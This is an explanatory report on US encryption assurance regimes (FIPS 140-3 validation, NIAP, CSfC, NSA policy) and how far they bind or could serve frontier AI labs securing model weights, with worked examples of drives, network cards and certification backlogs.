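# Government assurance regimes for encrypting high-value data, and how frontier AI labs measure up to them

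## What are these regimes, and whom do they bind?

An assurance regime for encryption is the set of standards, laboratory tests and approvals a government uses to check that a product protects data as its maker claims. Two agencies run most of the US regime. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the standards for civilian agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the rules for national security systems, which are government systems that handle classified information or serve military or intelligence functions. Canada takes part in some of NIST's testing, and other governments have their own schemes.

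Governments developed these regimes to protect state secrets and government records. The regimes now matter to companies that train frontier AI models because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that a thief could copy and run. Few of the rules apply to these companies by law, but it is harder to tell which ones do than it first appears.

### Data in transit, data at rest and their keys

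Data in transit is data moving across a network, and data at rest is data stored on a drive or other medium. In both cases, most of the encryption is done with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to scramble the data and to recover it. The standard cipher, AES, is fast enough for heavy traffic, but both ends need the same key before they can start.

Public-key cryptography deals with that difficulty. Each party has a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Two machines that share no secret can then agree on a symmetric key even if an eavesdropper can read their messages, a step known as key establishment. The same mathematics allows digital signatures. The holder of the private key signs a message or a piece of firmware, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A typical connection uses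 public-key methods briefly at the start and a symmetric cipher for everything after. A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the long-established public-key methods, so governments have set dates for replacing them.

These tools work at different places in a system. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two directly connected devices, such as a server and the switch it plugs into. The switch decrypts each frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so the data is unencrypted inside the switch. IPsec encrypts Internet Protocol packets and can protect them across any number of switches and routers. A companion protocol, IKEv2, negotiates its keys. TLS runs between two applications, such as a browser and a website. Drive encryption protects data on the storage medium. In a self-encrypting drive, the controller encrypts everything written to the medium,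 while other products encrypt the data in the operating system. Someone who pulls an encrypted drive out of a rack gets only ciphertext, but an intruder on the running machine can read files once the drive has unlocked.

### From algorithm test to authorised system

A product whose vendor says it "uses AES-256" may still fail to protect data. Its code may contain errors, its keys may come from a poor random number generator, it may send some traffic unencrypted, or the customer may configure it badly. The steps of assurance address these problems in roughly that order, and a different body makes the decision at each step.

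The first step is to validate the algorithm's implementation. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a vendor goes to an accredited laboratory and declares what its implementation supports, such as the message lengths accepted by a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint. A NIST server generates matching test inputs, the implementation runs them, and the server checks the outputs. If they are correct, NIST lists the implementation. NIST never receives the code or the chip. The certificate is therefore good evidence that the implementation computes the right answers, but it doesn't cover where the keys come from or who can read them.

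Module validation applies to cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software inside a defined boundary that performs encryption and holds keys. The standard is FIPS 140-3 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140-3), and an algorithm needs a certificate before it can be listed as approved. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Independent laboratories test each module, then programme staff review the laboratory's submission and decide whether to issue a module certificate, which normally stays active for five years. More than 1,000 modules currently have one.

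The certificate is decisive for a federal agency because NIST treats data encrypted without it as unprotected plaintext. The rule is about evidence, since a validated chip and an unvalidated one may run the same cipher, but the agency has an independent test only of the validated one.

The certificate also covers only the module. A vendor may build a validated module into a larger product and advertise it as "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST warns that validation gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. "Compliant" is a weaker claim, meaning that the vendor believes the product meets the standard but nobody has validated it.

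Product evaluation covers the device or program around the module. The NSA manages the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees these evaluations in the United States under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) describes the procedure. The vendor chooses one of nine commercial laboratories and works with it to select a protection profile, a published set of security requirements for one type of product, such as a network device. The laboratory tests the product against the profile and searches public records for known vulnerabilities. NIAP then reviews the laboratory's report and, if it accepts the result, certifies the product and adds it to the Product Compliant List.

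This step builds on the algorithm certificate rather than the module certificate. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), a presentation by NIAP's director, lists two NIST certificates that an evaluation requires, one for the algorithms and one for the entropy source, the component that supplies random numbers. *NIAP Update* (Hale, 2017), an older presentation, quotes the policy that made an algorithm certificate the minimum, and adds that the Department of Defense separately required a module certificate for the products it bought. A product can therefore have a NIAP certificate without a FIPS 140 certificate, or the reverse, so a buyer who wants both has to ask for both.

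Classified data needs a further approval, which can be obtained in two ways. One is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), for which the NSA publishes reference designs called capability packages. These designs protect data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that a flaw in one layer is less likely to expose it. For traffic between sites, each layer can be IPsec or MACsec. Customers must choose products from the NSA's components list. Listing requires a successful Common Criteria evaluation and a separate agreement with the NSA. Rolf notes that the NSA may also require security options that are voluntary for NIAP's list.

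The other way is to use a Type 1 encryptor, a device the NSA has certified to protect classified data with a single layer of encryption. These devices are largely outside the commercial sequence because NIAP does not evaluate government off-the-shelf products. In its published answers to questions about CSfC, the NSA says the commercial programme is an alternative to Type 1 and has not replaced it, although agency policy is to consider CSfC first.

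An authorising official decides whether the installed system, including its wiring, configuration and staff, may operate. This official is a senior person in the organisation that will run the system, and accepts or rejects the risk of operating it. CSfC explicitly divides that risk. The NSA accepts the risk inherent in the published design, while the customer's authorising official is responsible for ensuring that the fielded system follows the design and continues to do so. The customer must also register the solution with the NSA and renew the registration, normally every year. An authorising official at a civilian agency has fewer prior approvals to check, because an ordinary civilian system needs validated modules but not a NIAP certificate or NSA approval of its design.

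### Who is legally bound

The law binds civilian agencies most directly. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, NIST drafts security standards and submits them to the Secretary of Commerce. Title 40 directs the Secretary to prescribe standards for federal information systems, and makes those that set minimum security requirements "compulsory and binding". Agency heads may adopt stricter standards but not weaker ones. Before 2002, the statute let the Secretary waive a standard if compliance would harm an operator's mission or cost too much, but the current text has no such clause. FIPS 140 applies only after an agency specifies that information needs cryptographic protection, and the module providing that protection must then have a certificate.

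Title 40 excludes national security systems from the Secretary's power and leaves their standards to other law and to the President. Title 44 of the U.S. Code (2018) defines these systems by function or by the presence of classified information, so an unclassified system can qualify if it serves intelligence, cryptologic work for national security, command of military forces, weapons, or another purpose critical to military or intelligence missions. The President's instructions are in National Security Directive 42 of 5 July 1990. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, issues binding policies in this area, and its *NSA-Approved Commercial Solution Guidance* cites the directive as its authority. The director of the NSA serves as National Manager for these systems.

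Three of the committee's policies matter most for encryption:

- Policy 11 requires agencies to buy commercial products for these systems from NIAP's list. The current edition dates from February 2025, but CNSS's *National Information Assurance Acquisition Policy* (2003) traces the policy back to January 2000.
- Policy 7 governs CSfC, including the duty to register.
- Policy 15 governs the choice of algorithms.

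It is less clear than much commentary implies that FIPS 140-3 itself binds national security systems. *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* (Vaughan, 2024) includes systems under the committee's rules among those that must comply. But the notice that issued the standard (Federal Register, 2019) refers to commercial cryptography that protects non-national-security information, and the exclusion in Title 40 also suggests that the standard does not bind these systems. The simplest way to reconcile these sources is that defence purchasing rules and the committee's own policies, rather than the Secretary of Commerce, require module validation for these systems. A vendor who wants to sell to the military faces much the same requirement either way.

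The statute applies to a contractor that runs a system on an agency's behalf, because that system is a federal information system. Contracts impose other duties. A typical clause in Law Insider's *Cybersecurity Technical Considerations Sample Clauses* requires a supplier to the Department of Defense to deliver products with NIAP or FIPS validation. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's page and so a weaker authority, names the main programmes that apply the FIPS requirement to private firms: FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, and CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for its contractors. A cloud provider's FedRAMP obligations cover only the service it offers to agencies.

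Federal contracts may soon impose encryption requirements more widely. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gives the council that writes federal purchasing regulations 180 days, until about 19 December 2026, to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's FIPS by the end of 2030. The order does not define "covered contractors". The rule would change little for an AI company if it applied only to systems that hold government data, but a great deal if it applied to all the systems of any firm with a federal contract.

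A private lab's own training cluster is currently outside all of these regimes in the normal case. No agency operates it, it holds no classified information, and the company trains the model for its own purposes. Title 40 might be read to cover such a cluster, because its definition of a federal information system includes one used or operated "by a contractor of an executive agency". Read literally, that definition would cover even the payroll server of a lab that sold a few chatbot subscriptions to one agency.

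The narrower reading, in which the contractor must be acting for the agency, is far more plausible. The applicability clause of FIPS 140-3, which Vaughan reproduces, covers only modules that agencies operate or that others operate for them. The June order also supports this reading, since the President would have had little reason to ask for a new purchasing rule if the statute already covered every contractor's systems. A lab's legal position changes when it runs a dedicated system for an agency, takes in classified data or signs a contract with broader terms.

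A lab may still adopt the standards voluntarily. Any organisation can select products from NIAP's list, as the DoD Office of Inspector General points out, and the NSA's capability packages are public. But registration with the NSA is for national security systems, so a lab that copied a CSfC design would have the architecture without the government having accepted its risk.

### The reference cluster

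A specific example machine makes it easier to judge what these regimes would demand of an AI company. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular company's equipment. An accelerator is a processor built for AI workloads, and the fabric is the high-speed network that connects the accelerators. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser state, the extra numbers the training algorithm needs to resume.

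| Quantity | Value | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16,384 | Assumption |
| Network port per accelerator | 400 Gb/s | Assumption |
| Total port capacity | About 6.55 Pb/s | 16,384 × 400 Gb/s |
| Model size | 1 trillion parameters | Assumption |
| Weights | 2 TB | 2 bytes per parameter |
| Training checkpoint | 14 TB | 14 bytes per parameter |

The 14 bytes correspond to a common arrangement of a 2-byte working copy of each parameter, a 4-byte copy at higher precision, and two 4-byte running averages that the optimiser maintains. The total port capacity counts one direction only and is the traffic encryption would have to handle if every port ran at full speed.

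The weights are small relative to the network's bandwidth. A single 400 Gb/s port running at full rate could carry all 2 TB of them out of the cluster in 40 seconds, and the whole checkpoint in under five minutes.

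## What does a FIPS 140-3 certificate prove about a network card or a drive?

The assurance a FIPS 140-3 certificate provides about a network card or a drive depends mainly on where the vendor drew the module's boundary and how the operator configures the device. Vendors describe both in a public security policy that accompanies the certificate.

### What the laboratory examines

The boundary can enclose a whole drive, one chip, part of a chip or a software library. The laboratory examines the components inside it and the ports through which data, commands and keys cross it, but nothing outside. Two similar devices can therefore have certificates at the same level even though the laboratory examined much more of one than of the other.

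Inside the boundary, the module must use algorithms that NIST approves. Some modules also offer older or proprietary algorithms, which the standard permits if the module indicates when it is performing an approved service. The certificate covers only the approved services.

The module must also test itself. When it powers up, it checks that its firmware has not been altered. Before it first uses an algorithm, it runs the algorithm on a stored input and compares the output with a known answer. Before it accepts new firmware, it verifies the vendor's signature. If a test fails, the module must enter an error state and stop its cryptographic work. These tests catch corruption and hardware faults, but a badly designed module could pass all of them.

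NIST validates entropy sources separately. The vendor describes the physical noise source and supplies raw samples, and the laboratory uses them to estimate how many bits an attacker could not predict.

Finally, the module must provide a way to destroy its keys, which the standard calls zeroisation. On a self-encrypting drive, destroying a 32-byte key makes terabytes of data unreadable at once, whereas overwriting the data could take hours.

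### What each level adds

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels, which differ most in the protection they require against an attacker who has physical possession of the device. The levels do not rank the strength of the encryption, since a Level 1 module and a Level 4 module may both use AES-256.

| Level | Physical protection | Authentication | Destruction of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts, with no tamper protection | None required | The operator may follow a manual procedure |
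| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering | By role, such as administrator or user | The module erases the keys itself |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard resin; opening a cover triggers erasure; safeguards or tests for abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual identity | As at Level 2 |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual identity, with more than one factor | Immediate and impossible to interrupt |

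A Level 2 seal helps only if someone inspects it, which is a lot of work in a cluster with 16,384 network ports. Level 3 is the lowest level that requires the device itself to react to an intruder.

The laboratory rates each area of the standard separately, and the overall level is the lowest of these ratings. A buyer who cares about physical attack should therefore check the physical security rating instead of the overall level.

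### A data-centre drive

SanDisk's *Ultrastar® DC SN650 BiCS5 NVMe® TCG Opal SSD, SED* (2026) is the security policy for a self-encrypting flash drive. The testing laboratory, atsec, dates the validation to 18 June 2026 in its list, *Cryptographic Testing*.

SanDisk drew the boundary at the hard, opaque surface of the drive's case. The controller, the flash memory and all the firmware are inside, and SanDisk excluded no components. But the drive reaches only Level 1 overall. Its authentication meets Level 2, but its physical security is at Level 1, and SanDisk marks resistance to non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from a chip's power consumption, as "N/A". Samsung's *SSD FIPS 140-3 Security Policy* for the PM9A3, another NVMe drive, also claims Level 1. atsec lists an Ultrastar hard drive validated at Level 2 in July 2026. A buyer therefore can't conclude from a certificate alone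 that anyone has tested the drive's tamper protection.

If a thief takes the SN650, the security of its data depends heavily on the PIN. The firmware derives a key from the PIN and uses it to encrypt the keys that protect the data. The PIN can be 12 to 32 bytes long. SanDisk calculates that an attacker who tries one PIN every 2.1 milliseconds has about a 4 in 10²⁵ chance of guessing a 12-byte PIN within a minute, assuming every byte is random. A 12-character phrase that an administrator can remember would be much easier to guess, but the drive would have the same certificate.

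The policy shows how conservative entropy estimates can be. The drive samples 32 ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably. SanDisk estimates that each 32-bit sample contains only 2.69 bits of entropy. The drive therefore joins 160 samples, with about 430 bits of entropy, to seed its random number generator. SanDisk counts 287 of these bits as the seed's security strength, and the requirement is 256.

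The approved services include activating the drive's locking feature, authenticating an operator, and encrypting and decrypting user data. The drive has no unapproved security functions that an operator might select by mistake. An administrator, whom the standard calls a crypto officer, sets the PINs and decides which ranges of the drive to lock. After the officer unlocks a range, the host computer can read and write it without authenticating again. SanDisk treats the host's operating system as trusted, and the drive encrypts data only after receiving it from the host. The certificate therefore gives no assurance of protection against an intruder who controls the host.

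It also depends on settings that the operator must maintain. The drive and its firmware download control must both lock whenever the drive loses power. An administrator might turn off the drive's automatic locking so that servers can restart without anyone entering a PIN. The drive would still encrypt everything with AES, but a thief who pulled it from the rack while it was unlocked could plug it in elsewhere and read it. SanDisk's policy classes a drive with automatic locking turned off as noncompliant.

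NIST's entry for a module may include caveats, which are short conditions on the certificate. A common one says the validation applies only when the module runs in its approved mode. Another requires the operator to install and configure the module as its security policy directs. For the SN650, such a caveat would mean keeping the lock settings in place.

### Encryption on drives and on links

Drives normally use a mode of AES called XTS. It divides a sector of the drive into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each one as C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T. P is the original block, C is the encrypted block, E is AES encryption with the key K₁, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. T is a value that the drive computes from a second key, K₂, the sector's number and the block's position in the sector. Because T changes with location, identical blocks in different places produce different ciphertext.

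XTS ciphertext is exactly as long as the data. This suits a drive, whose sectors have a fixed size, but it leaves no room for a tag that would reveal tampering, so XTS protects confidentiality but not integrity. Changing one bit of ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block of the decrypted data, or eight parameters of the reference model's weights, and the drive returns the damaged block as if it were genuine. An attacker without the key cannot choose what the altered block will decrypt to, but can put back an older copy of a sector. An operator who wants to detect such changes in a checkpoint has to add a hash or a signature in software.

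NIST approves XTS only for storage. FIPS 140-3 requires the module to check that XTS's two keys differ, because identical keys allow certain attacks. SanDisk's drive compares them whenever it generates a set of keys for deriving its data encryption keys.

The key length is less clear. SanDisk's table of approved algorithms lists 128-bit keys for XTS, while its table of security functions lists 256-bit keys for encrypting user data. The discrepancy may arise because XTS uses two AES keys, and two 128-bit keys total 256 bits. A buyer whose rules require AES-256 would have to check algorithm certificate A3410 or ask SanDisk.

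Network links usually use a different mode, GCM, which adds a tag to each message so the receiver can detect any alteration. GCM derives a stream of bits from the key and an initialisation vector, a value that must never repeat under the same key. It then combines the stream with the message using XOR (⊕). If the vector repeats, so does the stream, and an eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets P₁ ⊕ P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the original messages. Repetition can also expose the secret value used to compute the tags, which would let an attacker forge messages.

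NIST requires the probability of repeating a vector under the same key to be no more than 1 in 2³². A module can build its vectors from a counter or from random bits. If it uses random bits, it may encrypt at most 2³² messages under one key. To pass FIPS 140-3 testing, the module must also either generate the vector inside its own boundary or follow a protocol that guarantees uniqueness, such as TLS, IPsec or MACsec. It must also ensure that a loss of power cannot set the counter back while the old key is still in use.

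The counter can run out quickly at the speed of an AI cluster. The original version of MACsec numbers frames with a 32-bit counter. A 400 Gb/s port sending 1,500-byte packets transmits about 32 million frames a second, so it would need a new key every time the counter ran out, a little over every two minutes. A later version has a 64-bit counter, which would last for thousands of years at the same rate. A reader of a fast network card's security policy should therefore check which version the laboratory tested.

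### Validated modules and the products around them

Some products are validated modules, some are "compliant" only in their vendors' opinion, and others contain a validated module without being one. KIOXIA (2024), for instance, offers a self-encrypting version of its CM7 data-centre drives "utilizing" a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 module. This wording does not specify how much of the drive is inside the module's boundary.

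Such claims will probably become more common as manufacturers validate parts of chips. In a sub-chip validation, the vendor draws the boundary around a block of circuitry within a larger chip, together with its firmware. It can then reuse the block in several products without validating each one from scratch. NIST's list of modules under review on 30 November 2026 includes sub-chips from KIOXIA and Samsung, and its list of modules still in laboratory testing includes two from Micron. For these modules, the physical security rating applies to the chip's package. A drive with a Level 2 sub-chip may have a case that anyone can open without leaving a trace, so the sub-chip's rating is not directly comparable with the Level 1 of SanDisk's whole drive.

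NIST's *Validated Modules* advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and states that the validated module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. That statement matters for a network card, which might use a validated block to store keys and an unvalidated engine to encrypt packets. The buyer should then compare the version in the letter with the one in NIST's database. If the versions differ, NIST says, the vendor is not offering a validated solution.

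A certificate applies only to the hardware and firmware versions that the laboratory tested. The SN650's policy covers one model, WUS5BB1A1E9ELE8, with hardware version 0TS2411 and firmware RA210003. SanDisk says that any other firmware is outside the validation and needs a separate one. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025), the monthly document that lists new certificates, likewise allows a vendor to label a product as complying only while the product continues to use the validated version. When a vendor fixes a vulnerability, operators must therefore choose between installing the fix and losing the validation, or keeping the validation and running code with a known flaw.

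The buyer should also check the certificate's status. Federal agencies should not put a module with "historical" status into a new system, though they may decide to accept the risk of keeping it in an existing one. They cannot rely on a revoked certificate. Even when a certificate is active, NIST has not tested the module's reliability or assessed its supply chain or who owns its supplier.

### Which cluster network cards have certificates

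Many AI clusters use network cards from NVIDIA. Its ConnectX-7 card runs at up to 400 Gb/s and, according to NVIDIA (2025), can encrypt TLS, IPsec and MACsec traffic in hardware. NVIDIA sells otherwise similar ConnectX-7 cards with encryption enabled or disabled, so some buyers may not have this capability. NVIDIA's *Firmware Compatible Products* describes the ConnectX-7 board for its GB200 NVL systems as "Crypto Enabled". NVIDIA uses the same label for several models of the BlueField-3, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors that can take over networking, storage and security work from the server. The label describes a feature and does not mean that the card has been validated.

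There is no clear public evidence that either product line has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that neither does. NIST's lists for November 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 name 102 newly certified modules, none from NVIDIA. Those modules are at most a tenth of all modules with active certificates, and NVIDIA does have a certificate for another product, since Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports a Level 2 certificate for that processor. A GPU's certificate does not cover the network card beside it. To settle the matter, a buyer would need to search NIST's database for the exact card or get a certificate number from NVIDIA.

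More is known about cards from other chip makers and the large cloud companies. The table uses NIST's two lists and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* pages, which track each module's progress through NIST's review.

| Module | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module | Reached finalisation on 14 May 2026 | sec-certs |
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | Reached finalisation on 5 June 2026 | sec-certs |
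| Microsoft DPU FunOS Cryptolib | In review since 28 October 2026 | NIST |
| Intel Inline Crypto Engine (two entries) | Awaiting resubmission since 3 June 2026 | NIST |
| AWS Nitro Networking Cryptographic Module | In laboratory testing since September 2025 | NIST |
| Google Inline Crypto Engine | In laboratory testing since February 2026 | NIST |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module | In review on 6 November 2026; outcome unclear | sec-certs |

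Finalisation is the last stage before NIST issues a certificate. NIST no longer displays entries for the Intel control-plane module or the AWS security engine, so both probably now have certificates. NVIDIA's Vera module is also absent from the entries displayed on 30 November, but its last recorded stage was review. It may have received a certificate or be one of nine modules whose names NIST withholds.

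The names suggest that several of these modules cover only part of a card. A control plane manages connections and settings, while the data plane carries the traffic, so a certificate for Intel's control-plane module might prove little about the engine that encrypts packets. AWS lists its Nitro security engine and its networking module separately, and only the first had reached finalisation. A buyer could treat the encrypted link on either company's card as validated only if the security policy showed that the packet engine is inside the module's boundary and how it generates its initialisation vectors.

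The switch at the other end of a MACsec link needs its own certificate. NIST certified a group of Juniper switches and routers with MACsec in January 2026, for example. If a federal agency connected a certified switch to a card without a certificate, the link would still be unvalidated, because the card encrypts and decrypts the same traffic.

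## How long does certification take, and how far does it trail the hardware?

A vendor that sends a new chip for testing will probably wait more than a year for a FIPS 140-3 certificate. NVIDIA waited about 29 months for its H100 processor's certificate and received it more than four years after announcing the product. The government's share of the wait fell sharply during 2026, so vendors and laboratories now account for more of it.

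### From the laboratory to the certificate

The vendor first signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and delivers the module and its documentation. The module can then appear on a public list of modules under test, which NIST describes as a marketing service for vendors. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) has no detailed information about these modules and does not know when the laboratory will finish. Delays at this stage come from the laboratory or from the vendor, which may have to fix a test failure or supply missing documents. Some modules stay on the list for years. On 28 November 2026 it still included a Pure Storage encryption module added in March 2024, and AWS's Nitro networking module had been there for more than 14 months.

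When the laboratory submits its test report, the module moves to the CMVP's list of modules in process. The laboratory must pay NIST a cost recovery fee before the review begins, and the CMVP then assigns the report to reviewers as they become available. The reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which answers them with the vendor's help, and the CMVP checks the answers. A serious problem may require a new submission.

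The table shows how long two modules from the previous section spent at each stage, according to sec-certs, which archives NIST's lists. The last column gives the number of modules at each stage on NIST's list of 30 November 2026.

| Stage | Who must act | AWS Nitro card security engine | Intel network-card control plane | Modules on 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | Laboratory | Not recorded | Not recorded | 3 |
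| Pending review | CMVP, or the laboratory if the fee is unpaid | 329 days | 250 days | 13 |
| Review | CMVP | 25 days | 50 days | 69 |
| Comment resolution (laboratory) | Laboratory and vendor | 9 days | 40 days | 52 |
| Comment resolution (CMVP) | CMVP | 14 days | 1 day | 19 |
| Pending resubmission | Laboratory and vendor | None | None | 13 |
| Finalisation | CMVP | Under a day | Under a day | 3 |
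| Total | | At least 377 days | At least 341 days | 172 |

NIST withholds the names and stages of nine more modules, which bring the total in process to 181. The durations exclude each module's time in the laboratory.

The AWS module spent 87% of this time waiting for a reviewer, and the Intel module spent 73%. The first review took 25 days for AWS and 50 days for Intel. Adding reviewers would have sped up both certifications far more than simplifying the tests.

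By late November 2026, the longest delays were mostly on the laboratories' side. Every module under review, or waiting for the CMVP to check a laboratory's answers, had entered that stage on or after 30 July. But 19 of the 65 modules that needed a reply or a new submission from the laboratory had been waiting since before that date. The CMVP had been waiting since January for a reply about one group of Cisco 8800 routers, and since December 2025 for a new submission of a Swissbit key module.

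Unpaid fees can also stop a module indefinitely. Four entries for SK hynix drives began waiting for review between August and December 2025 and were still pending, while the other nine modules at that stage had all arrived since 28 October. NIST's list does not give the reason, but an unpaid fee is more likely than a shortage of reviewers, because newer reports have overtaken these four and all four come from one manufacturer's group.

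The CMVP can also put a module on hold, under conditions set out in its management manual. One extreme case, recorded in a sec-certs entry, is a Google module that encrypts data on its way to NVMe drives. It joined the list in June 2021 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and reached finalisation in May 2022. It stayed at that stage for 721 days, whereas modules from AWS and Intel passed through it in less than a day. The CMVP then put the Google module on hold twice, for 134 days in all, and it was still in process in September 2024.

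### Is the backlog shrinking?

The CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review in 2022 and soon fell behind. Corsec, a consultancy that guides vendors through certification, reports in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* that only 19 modules had completed the process by the time the CMVP intervened in 2024. Corsec also reports that the average government wait rose from 647 days in October to 728 days the following May.

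The CMVP responded with interim validations. A vendor that had submitted a module before 1 January 2024 could ask for a certificate without waiting for the full review. The CMVP began processing requests on 3 June 2024 and planned to accept them until 1 October. The certificates carried a caveat and lasted two years instead of five, though a vendor could make a further submission to extend the term to five years.

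Vendors could use an interim certificate to sell their products, but it relied more heavily on the laboratory's own findings. Corsec describes the approach as "trust but verify" and warned, when the CMVP first proposed it, that agencies might not accept the certificates. The earliest would have started to expire in June 2026 unless their vendors had extended them. The CMVP also introduced a new report format, which it expected to be significantly faster to review.

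The number of modules in process at the CMVP has since fallen by more than a third. It was 281 on 9 February 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and still 272 on 10 July, but it fell to 245 by 25 July and 181 by 30 November. The number under test in laboratories has fallen much less, from 243 on 2 November 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), to 226 on 28 November 2026.

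Certificate numbers suggest that the CMVP was working faster, though vendors withdrawing modules could also have lowered the total. The CMVP reached number 5151 on 28 January 2026, according to NIST, and number 5331 on 16 June, according to Mobile-ID's *NIST CMVP VALIDATION RECORD*, or about 1.3 certificates a day. atsec dates number 5445 to 28 July, or 2.7 a day over the following six weeks. These counts overstate the number of full reviews because they include certificates for rebranded copies of existing modules, which probably need less work. At 2.7 a day, the CMVP would need about 67 days to issue 181 certificates, if every laboratory answered promptly.

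The wait for a reviewer also appears much shorter. According to its sec-certs entry, NVIDIA's Vera module waited 26 days between reaching the fee stage on 21 August 2026 and entering review on 16 September. The AWS engine had waited 329 days for the same step. One module is weak evidence of the average wait, but the November list also supports a shorter one, since nothing on it apart from the four SK hynix entries had been pending review for more than 33 days.

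The new report format may have contributed to the acceleration. So may the deadline of 21 September 2026, when the CMVP was due to move every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate to its historical list. That gave vendors and reviewers a reason to finish replacements in time. The executive order of 22 June on post-quantum encryption came at roughly the same time as the acceleration but is unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the modules certified in July had already been in process for months.

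That change affected a large amount of working equipment. An encryptor with a FIPS 140-2 certificate protected data as well on 22 September as it had on the 20th, but its certificate was now historical, which keeps a module out of new federal systems. A vendor whose replacement was still among the 181 modules in process in November had no active certificate to offer a new federal customer. A buyer outside government can infer little about the device's security from the change in status. The change does mean that the laboratory tested the device against an older standard and that the vendor may have stopped maintaining the validated version.

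### The NVIDIA H100

The H100 shows how much time can pass before a module even reaches the CMVP.

| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | NVIDIA announces the H100 | 0 |
| 22 February 2024 | The H100 joins the list of modules under test | 23 |
| Autumn 2025 | The H100 is still under test | At least 42 |
| 25 July 2026 | The CMVP is checking the laboratory's answers to its comments | 52 |
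| 28 or 29 July 2026 | The CMVP issues certificate 5446 | 52 |

The certificate's date is inferred from those of certificates with nearby numbers. atsec dates certificate 5445 to 28 July. Thales TCT, which makes hardware for storing keys, holds certificate 5450. *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*, in Intelligence Community News, reports that the company announced its validation on 29 July.

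NVIDIA's module therefore spent at least 19 months under test and no more than about ten with the CMVP. Even with an instant government review, the certificate would have come more than three years after the product's announcement. The 23 months before testing are harder to explain, though part of the reason may be that the security features were not ready. One of these is confidential computing, which protects data while the processor is using it. In July 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) described the H100 as NVIDIA's flagship, but the paper was still labelled "Early Access".

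The certificate covers the H100 at Level 2. Corsec, which worked with NVIDIA on the validation, promotes the H100's confidential computing in its announcement, but the certificate covers that feature only if it falls within the module's boundary.

NVIDIA had moved on to its Blackwell generation by the time the H100 was certified, and its *trusted computing solutions release notes* covered the B200 by March 2026. The H100's certificate does not extend to the B200, which has different hardware and firmware. An agency that bought H100s in mid-2023 would have run them without a certificate for about three years. If it had waited for the certificate, it would have bought previous-generation hardware.

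NVIDIA may get its next products certified sooner after launch. Its Vera module, which belongs to the generation after Blackwell, entered the CMVP's process less than a month after the H100 left it. If vendors start testing during development and the CMVP keeps its waiting times short, the gap between launch and certificate could shrink from years to months. Vendors largely control when testing starts, because they decide when to send a module to the laboratory.

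### Security patches and validated versions

Certification also trails the software that runs on the hardware, because a device that receives a security patch no longer runs the validated version. In the reference cluster, one firmware update for the network cards could leave all 16,384 ports running an unvalidated version at once, even though the patched cards would probably be safer than before.

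The delay can recur with each of Apple's annual releases. Apple's encryption modules for OS 26 went to the laboratory on 17 October 2025, according to sec-certs. Four OS 26 entries were still in process on 30 November 2026, when the modules for OS 27 had been in the laboratory for more than a month. A user who installs each annual release could therefore move to OS 27 before the OS 26 modules are certified. By then, Microsoft modules for Windows 11 version 24H2 on NIST's list had been under test for nearly 20 months, since April 2025.

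The CMVP's main remedy is a shorter revalidation. A vendor can submit a fix for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, without retesting the entire module. The laboratory concentrates on what has changed, and the CMVP adds the new version to the existing certificate. Similar routes exist for modest updates and for changes that do not affect security. According to Corsec, the CMVP agreed in 2024 to accept CVE fixes even for interim certificates. This suggests that it considered the fixes too important to leave until the full review.

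This route reduces the work but still leaves a gap. The vendor has to prepare a submission, a laboratory has to examine it, and the patched version has no certificate until the CMVP finishes. Meanwhile, attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as it is published. If the vendor bundles the fix with new features, the change may be too large for the shorter process.

Vendors can limit the problem by having less of the drive validated. On SanDisk's SN650, a fix to the code that manages the flash memory changes the validated firmware even if the encryption code stays the same. With a sub-chip validation, the vendor could update the rest of the drive without affecting the certificate, but a flaw outside the validated part might still expose the data before the drive encrypts it.

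An agency that needs a patch urgently can install it and ask its authorising official to accept the risk while revalidation continues. It could also encrypt the most sensitive traffic a second time with a validated software library, though this would use more processor time. A private AI lab has an easier choice because the law does not require a certificate for its training cluster. It should normally install the patch, since a known, exploitable flaw is a greater danger than temporarily lacking a current certificate.

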